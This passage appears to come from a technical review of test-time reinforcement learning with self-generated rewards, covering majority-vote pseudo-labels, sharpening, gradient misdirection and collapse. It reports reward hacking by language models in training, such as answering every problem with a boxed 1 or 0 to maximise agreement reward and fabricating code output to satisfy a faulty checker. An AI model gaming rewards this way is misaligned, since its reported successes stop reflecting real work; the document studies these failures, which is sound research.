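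If $y$ is more probable and has the higher reward, its lead grows at a rate that depends on the reward. In the earlier group of eight answers, EMPO's rewards for the answers 12 and 7 are 0.5 and 0.25. With $\beta = 1$, a full update with these rewards multiplies the odds of 12 against 7 by 1.28, compared with 2.72 for the agreement reward.

He et al. call this a proof sketch and say that a rigorous version needs further conditions. The condition they state holds for RLSC, whose reward is the probability of the response, but it can fail for rewards that average over tokens. As in the earlier comparison of short and long answers, a long response can be less probable than a short one but have a higher average log-probability. Rewarding that average favours the less probable response. A reward based on token entropy can also favour the less probable response, because entropy doesn't depend on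 which token the sampler drew.

The proof sketch excludes Intuitor's self-certainty reward, which isn't always higher for more probable responses. He et al. argue informally that this reward still makes the model's predictions more concentrated. That may well be true of all these rewards in practice, but a model's predictions can become more concentrated without converging on its initial majority answer.

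*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoVo, a method that rewards answers based on the reasoning steps that lead to them rather than on how often they appear. After each step in a response, CoVo checks which of the group's final answers the model currently finds most probable. A response scores well if most of its steps already favour its own final answer and any steps that favour another answer come early. CoVo averages these scores over all responses with the same final answer, so an answer that appears 10 times can earn a higher reward than one that appears 40 times.

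He et al. review CoVo but leave it out of their general framework. CoVo's reward comes entirely from the model, so it strengthens a preference of some kind. But if any pattern in the model's probabilities counts as a preference, the claim that self-generated rewards strengthen existing preferences is true almost by definition and no longer predicts which answer the model will come to favor.

### Twenty-five problems, trained one at a time

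He and colleagues also looked for sharpening in individual problems. They picked 25 MATH-500 problems at random and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately for 100 epochs, with eight sampled answers per update. The reward was the average log-probability of the response, so the experiment tested a certainty reward, not majority voting. They tracked whether the model's greedy answer was correct and whether its highest-reward sample was correct.

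The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on 2 of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on 1. On the other 22, the model became more confident without any change in correctness. On the two problems that improved, the highest-reward response was usually correct even while the greedy answer was still wrong. On the one that got worse, the highest-reward response alternated between right and wrong.

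The result fits the idea that training mostly amplifies what the model already does. The two improvements fit it too, because greedy decoding picks one token at a time and can miss an answer that scores better over the whole response. But the experiment doesn't measure how often the model's preferred answer changed, because it counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as no change. With only 25 problems, the true rate of changes in correctness could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

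### When questions share weights

The theorem treats each question as if it had its own model. In TTRL, all questions share one set of weights, so each update combines the rewards from many questions and changes the answers to all of them.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) estimated how much a question's own reward contributes to the change in its answers. For two Qwen3 models, it contributed between 0.09% and 0.38% in batches of 64 to 128 questions, and for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct it contributed 0.83% in a batch of 64. Training on the other questions can therefore make a question's majority answer less probable, even though the question's own reward favours that answer. Both of the theorem's assumptions can then fail, because the majority answer's probability can fall and another answer can eventually win the vote.

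A simple model by Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, separates the two influences. Each of $N$ questions has the same two possible answers, plus and minus, and $z_i$ is the log-odds of plus on question $i$. On average,

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F(z_j)$$

The function $F$ is the average push from a question's own vote, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the questions are connected. When each vote has three answers, $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of answering plus, so a question on its own always moves towards its majority answer.

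With 500 questions and $\lambda = 0.1$, a question on which plus has a probability of 0.45 has its own push of −0.025, which becomes −0.00005 after dividing by 500. If the average push over all questions is +0.01, the shared term is +0.0001, twice as large and in the opposite direction, so the probability of plus rises on this question even though plus is the minority answer. In a language model, the shared term could represent a general habit, such as a preference for short answers or for a particular number.

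Hwang and colleagues measured this effect with real models. When 64 questions shared weights during training, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of them, compared with 83% without sharing. The researchers excluded questions on which the model was already nearly certain, so these percentages don't apply to questions in general.

Majorities also change in ordinary TTRL runs. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tracked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. Among the problems the model lost accuracy on or never solved, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none by the final third.

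The effect of a question's own reward probably depends on the size of the test set. Wilson and colleagues measured single updates on large, varied batches, whereas TTRL trains on the same 30 AIME problems 80 times. The theorem may be a better guide for small, repeated sets like this one.

Because a model uses the same weights for every question, training on some questions can improve or harm its answers to others. He et al. sampled answers to 1,024 questions once, fixed the rewards and made 1,024 updates. The agreement reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on separate AIME and AMC problems fell to zero. They present this as confirmation that training can reach the theoretical optimum. However, the formula for that optimum covers only the training questions, so the drop in accuracy on the other problems must come from the shared weights.

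### Information, ability and accuracy

Discussions of sharpening often combine the claims that the reward adds no information about a question, that training gives the model no new abilities, and that accuracy can't improve.

The claim about information is correct when the model trains on one question alone, because its outputs, and therefore the rewards, don't depend on which answer is right. Under the theorem's assumptions, the model ends up giving the answer that a vote over many of its samples would have chosen before training. When the same weights are trained on several questions, useful information about one question can come from the others, and even training on wrong labels sometimes improves answers to problems outside the training set.

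The theorem doesn't support the claim about accuracy. Suppose that the right answer is the most common on six of ten questions, with a share of 0.40, and that on the other four a wrong answer has 0.40 and the right one has 0.20. Pass@1 then starts at 32%. It rises to 57% after three full updates with $\beta = 1$ and approaches 60%, the share of questions on which the majority is right. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* calls this hidden knowledge, meaning that the model can recognise good responses by its own certainty but rarely produces them. Accuracy falls if the majority is right less often than a single attempt, which is the reverse of the condition that Shafayat and colleagues set for a useful reward.

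The theorem also has little bearing on new abilities, because an ability usually involves many questions. But it does imply a testable limit. If the model converged on its initial majority answer to every question, its pass@1 after training could not exceed its voting accuracy before training. In their appendix, He and colleagues compare the two, using votes of up to 1,024 answers.

| Model | Original model, maj@1024 | After TTRL, pass@1 |
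|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

The appendix lists the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the scores after training match the ones Zuo et al. report for AMC. On either benchmark, both models exceed the supposed limit by more than 10 points, so the assumptions must fail on a substantial share of the questions. He et al. conclude that TTRL "genuinely enhances" the model's ability, which is hard to reconcile with their main claim that self-generated rewards amplify preferences "rather than discovering new knowledge". But a model could also beat its earlier vote by learning to finish its answers within the token limit, without learning new mathematics.

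Wilson and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training Qwen3-4B-Base on separate problems and testing it on MATH-500. After 20 steps with agreement rewards, pass@1 had risen by 23.7 points but maj@64 by only 2.6. With gold labels, the gains were 26.2 and 9.9 points. Most of the improvement from agreement rewards therefore came from giving the majority answer more often, while gold labels did more to change which answer was the majority. Still, of 66 hard problems with a wrong majority answer at the start, 13 had a right one after training with agreement rewards, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

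Improvements of this kind seem rarer when TTRL trains on the test questions themselves. The extinction-window study tracked three models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500. It classified 44.5% of problems as correct throughout, 21.6% as having lost accuracy, and only 0.7% as having gone from unsolved to solved.

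## Why training on wrong pseudo-labels can still help

TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 although most of the pseudo-labels were wrong at first. At the start of training, 37% of the pseudo-labels matched the gold label (label accuracy), but 92% of sampled answers got the same reward from the pseudo-label as from the gold label (reward accuracy). Zuo and colleagues call the effect behind this gap "Lucky Hit" and consider it the most fundamental reason why TTRL works on hard benchmarks.

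### Lucky Hit

Suppose the true answer is 12, the pseudo-label is 7, and one attempt gives 31. The attempt gets a reward of 0, as it would with the gold label, because it matches neither. A wrong pseudo-label causes wrong rewards only for attempts that match it, which get 1 instead of 0, and for correct attempts, which get 0 instead of 1. If a fraction $v$ of attempts give the pseudo-label and a fraction $p$ give the correct answer, the reward accuracy on that question is $1 - v - p$.

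The model's wrong answers on AIME were widely scattered. Before training, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions, so few attempts matched a wrong pseudo-label. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which uses majority voting for in-context reinforcement learning, found a similar gap between label accuracy (16.56%) and reward accuracy (71.71%) on AIME 2024.

Reward accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from a reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with a pass@1 of 12.9% on AIME, so a rule that gave every attempt a 0 would have had a reward accuracy of about 87%. That rule would never change the weights, because every advantage would be zero.

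Training also makes Lucky Hits rarer. Once a wrong answer has 90% of the votes, at most 10% of the rewards on that question can be right. In the AIME run, reward accuracy later fell below its starting value but stayed above 75%, while label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%.

### Six correct rewards and a wrong update

Suppose the true answer is 12 and a group of eight attempts gives 7, 7, 5, 9, 31, 2, 18 and 40. The pseudo-label is 7. The two attempts that answer 7 wrongly get a reward of 1, and the other six correctly get 0, so reward accuracy is 75%. With GRPO, each 7 has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. The update favours 7 over the other wrong answers and does nothing to favour 12. With the gold label, all eight rewards would be 0 and the question would have no effect.

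If the last attempt gives 12 instead of 40, the gold label gives it an advantage of +2.65, while the pseudo-label gives it −0.58. Across the eight attempts, the two sets of advantages have a correlation of −0.22. This correlation is negative for every wrong pseudo-label in a group with at least one correct attempt, because the two labels never reward the same attempt:

$$\text{correlation} = -\sqrt{\frac{v\,p}{(1-v)(1-p)}}$$

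It is about −0.10 with $v = 0.15$ and $p = 0.05$, and −0.80 with $v = 0.6$ and $p = 0.3$. When answers are scattered, a wrong label therefore opposes the gold label less strongly, but it still can't favour the correct answer. *TRUER* (2026) similarly notes that rewarding a wrong consensus may reinforce the model's reasoning errors. If wrong labels help at all, the benefit must come from something the rewarded attempts share with good solutions, or from an effect on other questions.

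### Gains on other problems

He et al. looked for such an effect by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on six MATH-500 problems. For each problem, the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong. After training for 100 epochs per problem, they tested the model on two other problems, and its greedy answers to both changed from wrong to right.

This is weak evidence about voting, because the experiment used a certainty reward, the average log-probability of a response. The two test problems were also unusually favourable, since they were the only two of the earlier 25 that improved when the model trained on them directly. The model may have needed only a general push towards its more probable responses, which training on almost any problem could provide.

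The second experiment used majority voting. He et al. sampled 64 answers to each problem in the DAPO dataset and selected 32 problems on which a wrong answer received more than 40% of the votes. They then trained the model on these problems, using the majority answer among eight samples as the pseudo-label. Only one or two pseudo-labels were right at a few early steps, and none were right after 100 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and the 2023 AMC problems still improved.

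The model became more and more certain of wrong answers to the 32 training problems, so the run would have gained nothing for someone who needed those problems solved. Test-time adaptation is usually meant to improve answers to the same problems the model trains on, so gains on other problems are useful only if the adapted model will also be used to answer them.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems, half of which had wrong labels, and tracked whether the model's majority answer was correct. Accuracy at first rose at a similar rate on the correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, but later fell behind on the mislabelled ones. They attribute the early gains to shared weights, since learning to solve one problem can help the model solve another that has a wrong label.

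They also derive a limit on the share of wrong labels that this effect can overcome:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how much learning from correctly labelled problems helps with mislabelled ones, and $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on the two kinds of problem. If $G_c = G_n$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, up to a third of the labels can be wrong.

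The theorem assumes that the correct answer starts out more probable than the wrong label. That assumption is false when the wrong label is the model's most probable answer, so the theorem doesn't cover the hardest case for TTRL. Yang and colleagues also point out that a wrong label does more harm if the model can produce it, because a label that no attempt matches has no effect under GRPO. A majority pseudo-label always matches at least one attempt.

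### What a wrong label can teach

A wrong label can reward useful behaviour that has nothing to do with the answer. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and four of eight attempts reach the token limit without an answer while the other four give 7, 7, 5 and 12. If the pseudo-label is 7, the four finished attempts have a total advantage of +2.31 and the four unfinished ones have −2.31. If the pseudo-label is 12, the totals are +1.51 and −1.51. Training on either label therefore encourages the model to finish within the token limit.

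This matters for base models. In the first training step of an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, only 67% of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses had a readable answer. The share rose to 84% by step 8 of a run with gold labels. The experiment by He and colleagues on the 32 problems also used a base model, so better formatting could explain part of its improvement on AIME and AMC.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested how much a model learns from wrong labels beyond formatting. They started with the dataset Shao and colleagues had used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own wrong answers. With the help of GPT-5 Pro, they found that at least 16% of these supposedly wrong labels were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent expression.

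After removing the questionable labels, Zhu and Kang trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500, 10 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than a model trained with correct labels. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting something in the answer box. It beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but was less likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts.

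These results suggest that when every label is wrong, most of the benefit comes from better formatting. They don't show what happens in TTRL, which has some correct labels and recomputes its labels as the model changes, whereas Zhu and Kang kept theirs fixed. Random rewards also improved this same model, which is another reason not to treat every improvement as evidence that the labels taught it mathematics.

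### Adding up a batch

In October 2026, Wilson and colleagues proposed an explanation for why training on a mixture of right and wrong labels can help. They consider the combined update from a batch of questions, because in a large batch a question's own reward has little effect on its answers. A wrong label therefore matters mainly through what it adds to the errors on the other questions.

Let $G_{\text{gold}}$ be the update that gold labels would produce on a batch and $G_{\text{mv}}$ the update that majority votes produce on the same responses. Both are vectors, with one number for every weight in the model. Wilson and colleagues split the second into two parts:

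$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The shrinkage $\beta$ is the fraction of the gold update missing from the majority-vote update. The vector $E_\perp$ is perpendicular to the gold update, and its relative length, $R_\perp = \lVert E_\perp\rVert / \lVert G_{\text{gold}}\rVert$, measures the misdirection. If the gold update is a walk of 10 kilometres north and the majority-vote update is a walk of 8 kilometres north and 3 east, the shrinkage is 0.2 and the misdirection is 0.3. Misdirection changes what the model learns, whereas shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate.

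Misdirection depends on whether the errors on different questions point the same way. Suppose a vote causes errors of equal length on 100 questions. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their sum is about 10 times as long as one error. If they all point the same way, the sum is 100 times as long. In general, for $B$ vectors of typical length $s$ with average pairwise alignment $\rho$,

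$$\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i \right\rVert^2 = B s^2 \left(1 + (B-1)\rho\right)$$

Useful gradients from different problems have a small positive alignment, because solving those problems uses some of the same skills. For Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of about 0.022 between gold gradients on questions where the majority answer was correct. The alignment between the errors was at most 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward.

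The next table applies their formula to a hypothetical case in which half the labels are wrong, the errors are as long as the gold gradients, and the gold gradients have an alignment of 0.022.

| Questions in the batch | Misdirection if errors are unrelated | Misdirection if errors are as aligned as gold gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 256 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

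A larger batch reduces the misdirection towards zero when the errors are unrelated, even though half the labels are wrong, but the misdirection never falls below 0.5 when the errors are aligned.

### Gradients on five models

To compare rewards on identical responses, Wilson and colleagues computed the gradient of each response's log-probability and compressed it to 65,536 numbers. They could then weight the same gradients by the advantages from any reward. Each vote was taken among the 16 responses to a question.

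Two updates from different questions are never perfectly parallel, even with gold labels. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions into halves and measured three cosines, where 1 means that two updates have the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. $X$ compares the majority-vote update on one half with the gold update on the other, $Y$ compares the two gold updates, and $Z$ compares the two majority-vote updates. The corrected cosine is

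$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the three measured cosines are 0.360, 0.371 and 0.352, so the corrected cosine is close to 1 even though each measured one is low. The corrected cosine estimates how well the two updates would agree on an unlimited number of questions. Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.

| Model | Gold against gold | Majority vote against gold | Corrected cosine | 95% interval |
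|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 | 0.988 to 1.006 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 | 0.965 to 1.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 | 0.968 to 1.021 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 | 0.921 to 1.072 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 | 0.940 to 1.073 |

The estimates are close to 1 for all five models, though the Llama intervals are wide. A cosine of 0.921 would be an angle of about 23 degrees.

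In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the combined majority-vote update would still raise the expected gold reward on 82% of them. Nearly all of this benefit came from the other questions in the batch, and it was about as large as it would have been with gold labels.

The main comparison leaves out questions on which every attempt is wrong, because their gold gradient is zero. The group with two 7s and no 12 is one of these, so the comparison excludes the situation in which Lucky Hit is most common. When Wilson and colleagues put all these questions back for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine was 0.985, still consistent with 1, but misdirection within the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. On a test set where every attempt is wrong for most questions, wrong votes could therefore add a lot of movement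 in unhelpful directions.

### Random errors and shared errors

If the number of wrong rewards matters less than their pattern, two sets of rewards with the same accuracy could produce very different updates. Wilson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by flipping some of the gold rewards between 0 and 1. They either chose responses at random or applied the same rule to every question, taking the reward away from the longest correct responses and giving it to the shortest incorrect ones.

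| Reward | Share of wrong rewards | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, flipped at random | 9.8% | 1.003 |
| Gold, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Gold, flipped by response length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Gold, flipped by response length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Gold, flipped by response length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 |
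| Intuitor | – | 0.902 |
| Intuitor, adjusted for length | – | 0.969 |

With 20% random flips, a correct attempt gets an average reward of 0.8 and an incorrect one gets 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but correct attempts still earn more on average on every question. The expected update has the same direction as the gold update and is 60% as long. Flipping by length adds a preference for short responses on every question, and these errors build up instead of cancelling. Both rewards are about 80% accurate, which is further evidence that reward accuracy can't explain TTRL's gains.

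Certainty rewards also favour confident responses on every question. Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty, had corrected cosines of 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models after an adjustment for length. Its values on the two Llama models were 0.79 and 0.76. Without the adjustment, the value for Qwen2.5-7B was only 0.54. Wilson and colleagues didn't test RENT, so these results don't directly explain its frequent failures in the 2026 re-runs.

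Full training runs support the distinction between random and shared errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums with decimal numbers and introduced errors into the answer checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely affected final accuracy. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero, because the models learned to write code they couldn't run and then make up its output.

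Some shared errors are less destructive. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept their correct arithmetic and added the word at the start, so accuracy plateaued at a lower level but didn't collapse. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended largely on how common the rewarded behaviour was at first and whether it usually occurred with correct answers.

They also compared a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the true value with one that accepted errors on one side only. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it went worse, apparently because it consistently pushed the model towards overestimates or underestimates.

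### From single updates to a whole run

Two rewards can produce similar updates at each step and still lead to different models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes in one run and gold labels in another, using the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, misdirection in the majority-vote run had fallen from 0.43 to 0.24. Yet its maj@64 on the held-out MATH-500 problems was only 0.772, compared with 0.845 for the gold-label run. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap in a shorter comparison, so random errors within a batch are probably not the main cause.

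One possible cause is that small errors add up. The errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for gold gradients and 0.001 for a random reward. Over the nine steps Wilson and colleagues measured, the total error grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors were unrelated. The sharpening theorem describes a more direct cause, in which each vote strengthens an answer that then wins the next vote.

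The training evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one model, with runs of 26 steps and no KL penalty. Wilson and colleagues trained on 29,000 problems separate from the test set, so this was not test-time adaptation. They also measured raw gradients, but the optimiser used in training rescales each weight's gradient, which could change the direction of the update.

Their results give some support for recomputing labels. At step 20, they relabelled the current model's responses with the original model's majority answers. These old labels were almost as accurate as new ones (33% correct compared with 35%), but they produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% with new ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Shafayat and colleagues' finding that stored labels were more stable and about as accurate in the end, since smaller updates can make training more stable.

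### Small test sets and shared misconceptions

Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to work less well when a model sees the same questions repeatedly or makes the same mistake on many questions. They didn't test either case, so what follows is inference from their account.

A set of 30 AIME problems is too small for errors to cancel well. For three of the models, Wilson and colleagues estimated that the shared part of the gold signal outweighs the question-specific part only in batches larger than about 37 to 66 questions. Each question's own label also has more influence in a small batch. In batches of 16, that label accounted for 0.9% to 26% of the change in the question's answers, depending on the model.

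Training repeatedly on the same problems makes this worse. If a model makes 80 updates on new questions and the errors are unrelated, their sum is only about nine times as long as one error. If it sees the same 30 problems 80 times and the same wrong answers remain the pseudo-labels, the errors point the same way each time and their sum can be up to 80 times as long. The useful part of the update grows too, but the errors no longer shrink relative to it.

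The 32-problem experiment partly fits this prediction, since the wrong answers became permanent on the training problems. But TTRL improved many models on AIME 2024 despite 80 passes through the same 30 problems, so repetition alone doesn't make training fail. The share of questions whose majority answer is correct at the start probably matters a lot.

Distribution shift could cause shared errors in a test set of any size. Suppose a country raises its sales tax from 20% to 22% after a model's training data ends, and a shop adapts the model to 5,000 questions about invoices. The wrong pseudo-labels look unrelated because the final amounts all differ. But if most attempts at each question use 20% and a few use 22%, majority voting rewards the outdated rate every time. These errors don't cancel in a larger batch, whereas unrelated arithmetic mistakes largely would.

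The image experiments by Esmaeilkhani and Latecki may show a milder version of this. Voting that selects "bird" over "hummingbird" could also select "dog" over the name of a breed, and many such wrong labels together could teach the model to give more general answers. Nobody has measured whether the errors in those experiments share a direction. A researcher could check by computing the alignment of the errors on a sample of shifted questions with gold labels before adapting a model to the rest.

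## Collapse: when the reward rises and accuracy falls

In collapse, the self-generated reward keeps rising while accuracy falls. Wrong pseudo-labels do the most damage when they push a model in the same direction on many questions. In the extreme case, the model learns to give one answer to every question, so its attempts always agree and the agreement reward is at its maximum while accuracy is close to zero. Most of the long runs on large sets of hard problems ended in collapse, as did some runs on small test sets.

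### Why one answer for everything earns the maximum reward

On a single question, the average agreement reward is the share of attempts that match the most common answer. Over $N$ questions with $G$ attempts each, the expected reward is

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]\right] \le 1$$

Any model that always gives the same answer to the same question gets a reward of 1, even if the answer is wrong. For 30 AIME problems with 1,000 possible answers each, there are $10^{90}$ ways to choose one answer per problem. Only one is right on every problem, and 1,000 give the same answer to all 30.

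Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same response to every input is therefore an optimal policy, and that the model is likely to learn this policy if it is easier than learning to solve the problems. The formula alone doesn't favour a constant answer over correct ones, since both earn a reward of 1, but a model can learn a constant answer without using the question.

Suppose a model is slightly biased toward answering 1 when it can't solve a problem. On a hard problem, eight attempts might give six different wrong answers and two 1s, so 1 wins the vote. The model uses the same weights for every question, so rewarding those two attempts probably makes 1 a little more likely on other hard problems, where it then wins more votes. Training on other problems doesn't reinforce a wrong answer that suits only one problem in this way.

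This route to collapse depends on recomputing the labels. If 20 of 1,000 stored labels are 1, a model that always answers 1 earns an average reward of 0.02, but it earns an average reward of 1 when the labels come from its own current votes.

### The decline on DAPO

When Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then declined. At 16 problems per step, the model had seen at most 9,600 of the dataset's 17,398 problems by then. The decline began during the first pass through the data, so repeated problems can't have caused it.

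When accuracy fell, the agreement reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered every prompt with incoherent text and a boxed 1. The whole of one response was the word "espionage" followed by the boxed 1.

A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. On the easier MATH training set of 12,000 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed only after more than two passes (over 1,500 steps).

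### Sound reasoning, then a zero

A collapsed model can still reason correctly but give the wrong final answer. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,024 problems, with rewards set by a vote among 16 answers. They show two responses to science problems from Qwen2.5-3B at step 846. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for a wheel's maximum speed, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All its attempts ended in 0, so they all received the full reward.

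The model could evidently still do the science. The vote counts only the final answer, so changing the last few tokens was enough to earn the reward. Once the answer no longer depends on the reasoning, the reward no longer favors good reasoning. The incoherent text in the DAPO run may be a later stage of the same process.

The outcomes differed by model and subject:

| Model | Subject | Majority voting | Self-certainty |
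|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | mathematics | improved and stayed stable | collapsed after about 200 steps |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | science | improved | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B | science | improved, then collapsed after 500 steps | collapsed |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | mathematics | got worse while the reward rose | got worse while the reward rose |

The appendix reports a similar collapse on science for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so either both general models collapsed or one of the model names is wrong. Self-certainty did worse here than in the work of He and colleagues, who found that it was one of the two most stable rewards over a single pass through DAPO.

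Rahman and colleagues also trained on fixed labels, replacing some of them with the model's most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept improving with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, got worse once half the labels were wrong. Since Qwen models could improve despite so many fixed wrong labels, the number of wrong labels alone probably doesn't explain the collapse under voting. It also seems to matter that voted labels change as the model changes.

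Llama's weakness can be overcome, because resistance to collapse depends heavily on what a model learned before reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues first fine-tuned the Llama-3.2-3B base model on 43,500 mathematics problems. Later training with majority votes improved the model when the fine-tuning data contained full reasoning, but this training failed when the data contained only the final solutions to the same problems. Continued pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics made the gains larger, but only when combined with fine-tuning on the full reasoning.

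### What tuning can change

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with majority voting and changed one setting at a time. The defaults were 64 questions per step, eight answers per question, a temperature of 1.0 and no KL penalty.

| Setting | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6 or 0.8 | label accuracy became unstable early |
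| | 1.2 | stable for longer, but with a lower peak |
| Questions per weight update | 1 | collapse within 20 steps |
| KL penalty | 0.005 | collapse delayed by about 40 steps, with more variable training |
| Answers per question | 32 | collapse within 180 steps |
| | 16 | collapse within 220 steps |
| | 4 or 8 | no collapse in one pass, about 270 steps |

The number of questions per update matters because the software samples answers for all 64 questions before it changes the weights. If it then makes 64 small updates instead of one large one, most of those updates use answers and rewards from an outdated version of the model.

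More answers per question brought collapse forward, although Haoyu Wang and colleagues found that larger votes made training steadier. A larger vote helps only when the model's most probable answer is usually right, as it often was in the AMC experiment, and it speeds up the damage when that answer is usually wrong. Similarly, He and colleagues suggest that more answers strengthen the majority signal.

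In a longer run that combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Certainty rewards followed the same pattern, except that self-certainty was less sensitive to these settings but brought smaller gains.

He and colleagues conclude that collapse is a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem. Their results support this for the agreement reward as usually implemented, on a large and difficult dataset. But the four settings don't include the learning rate or the choice of questions, and Shafayat and colleagues avoided collapse within their training budget by using stored labels.

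### Small sets and easy sets

Dataset size made a clearer difference than most settings. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps, with 32 questions per step.

| Questions | Passes in 600 steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | stable |
| 128 | 150 | stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | collapse |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | collapse |

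Repeat runs used 32, 128 and 512 questions and three random seeds. None of the 32-question runs collapsed, and all of the 512-question runs did.

He and colleagues think that training on a small set of questions leads the model to memorise individual answers without changing its general behaviour. The KL divergence from the original model supports this, reaching only 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512. Shafayat and colleagues give a simpler explanation for their own stable run on the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The model soon settled on one answer per problem, and once its answers fully agreed, the reward stopped producing updates. Both explanations could be true, and either would make a stream of new questions riskier than a small fixed set, because new questions keep producing disagreement and therefore updates.

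Problem difficulty seems to matter at least as much as size. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, and saw no collapse in three passes (roughly 1,090 steps). Choosing the problems by vote share worked as well as choosing them with gold labels. They warn that collapse could still happen with more training.

The re-runs in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* provide a close match for the 512-question experiment. Both used about the same number of questions, questions per step and passes:

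| | DAPO subset | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Study | He and colleagues | Haoyu Wang and colleagues |
| Questions | 512 | 500 |
| Questions per step | 32 | 32 |
| Passes | 37.5 | 40 |
| Answers per vote | 8 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Models | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | five instruction-tuned models |
| Result | collapse with all three seeds | higher final accuracy for all five models |

A set of 500 questions is therefore not always too large, so there is no reason to treat 128 as a general safety limit. MATH-500 is easier than DAPO, so more of its majority answers are right, and the lower learning rate may also have helped.

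### Why test-time runs disagree

Test-time adaptation is a safe use of self-generated rewards, according to He and colleagues. Their main evidence is a run on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, again with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The agreement reward and the true accuracy both rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved. But three of the 30 TTRL runs by Haoyu Wang and colleagues collapsed: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on AIME 2025 and on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions.

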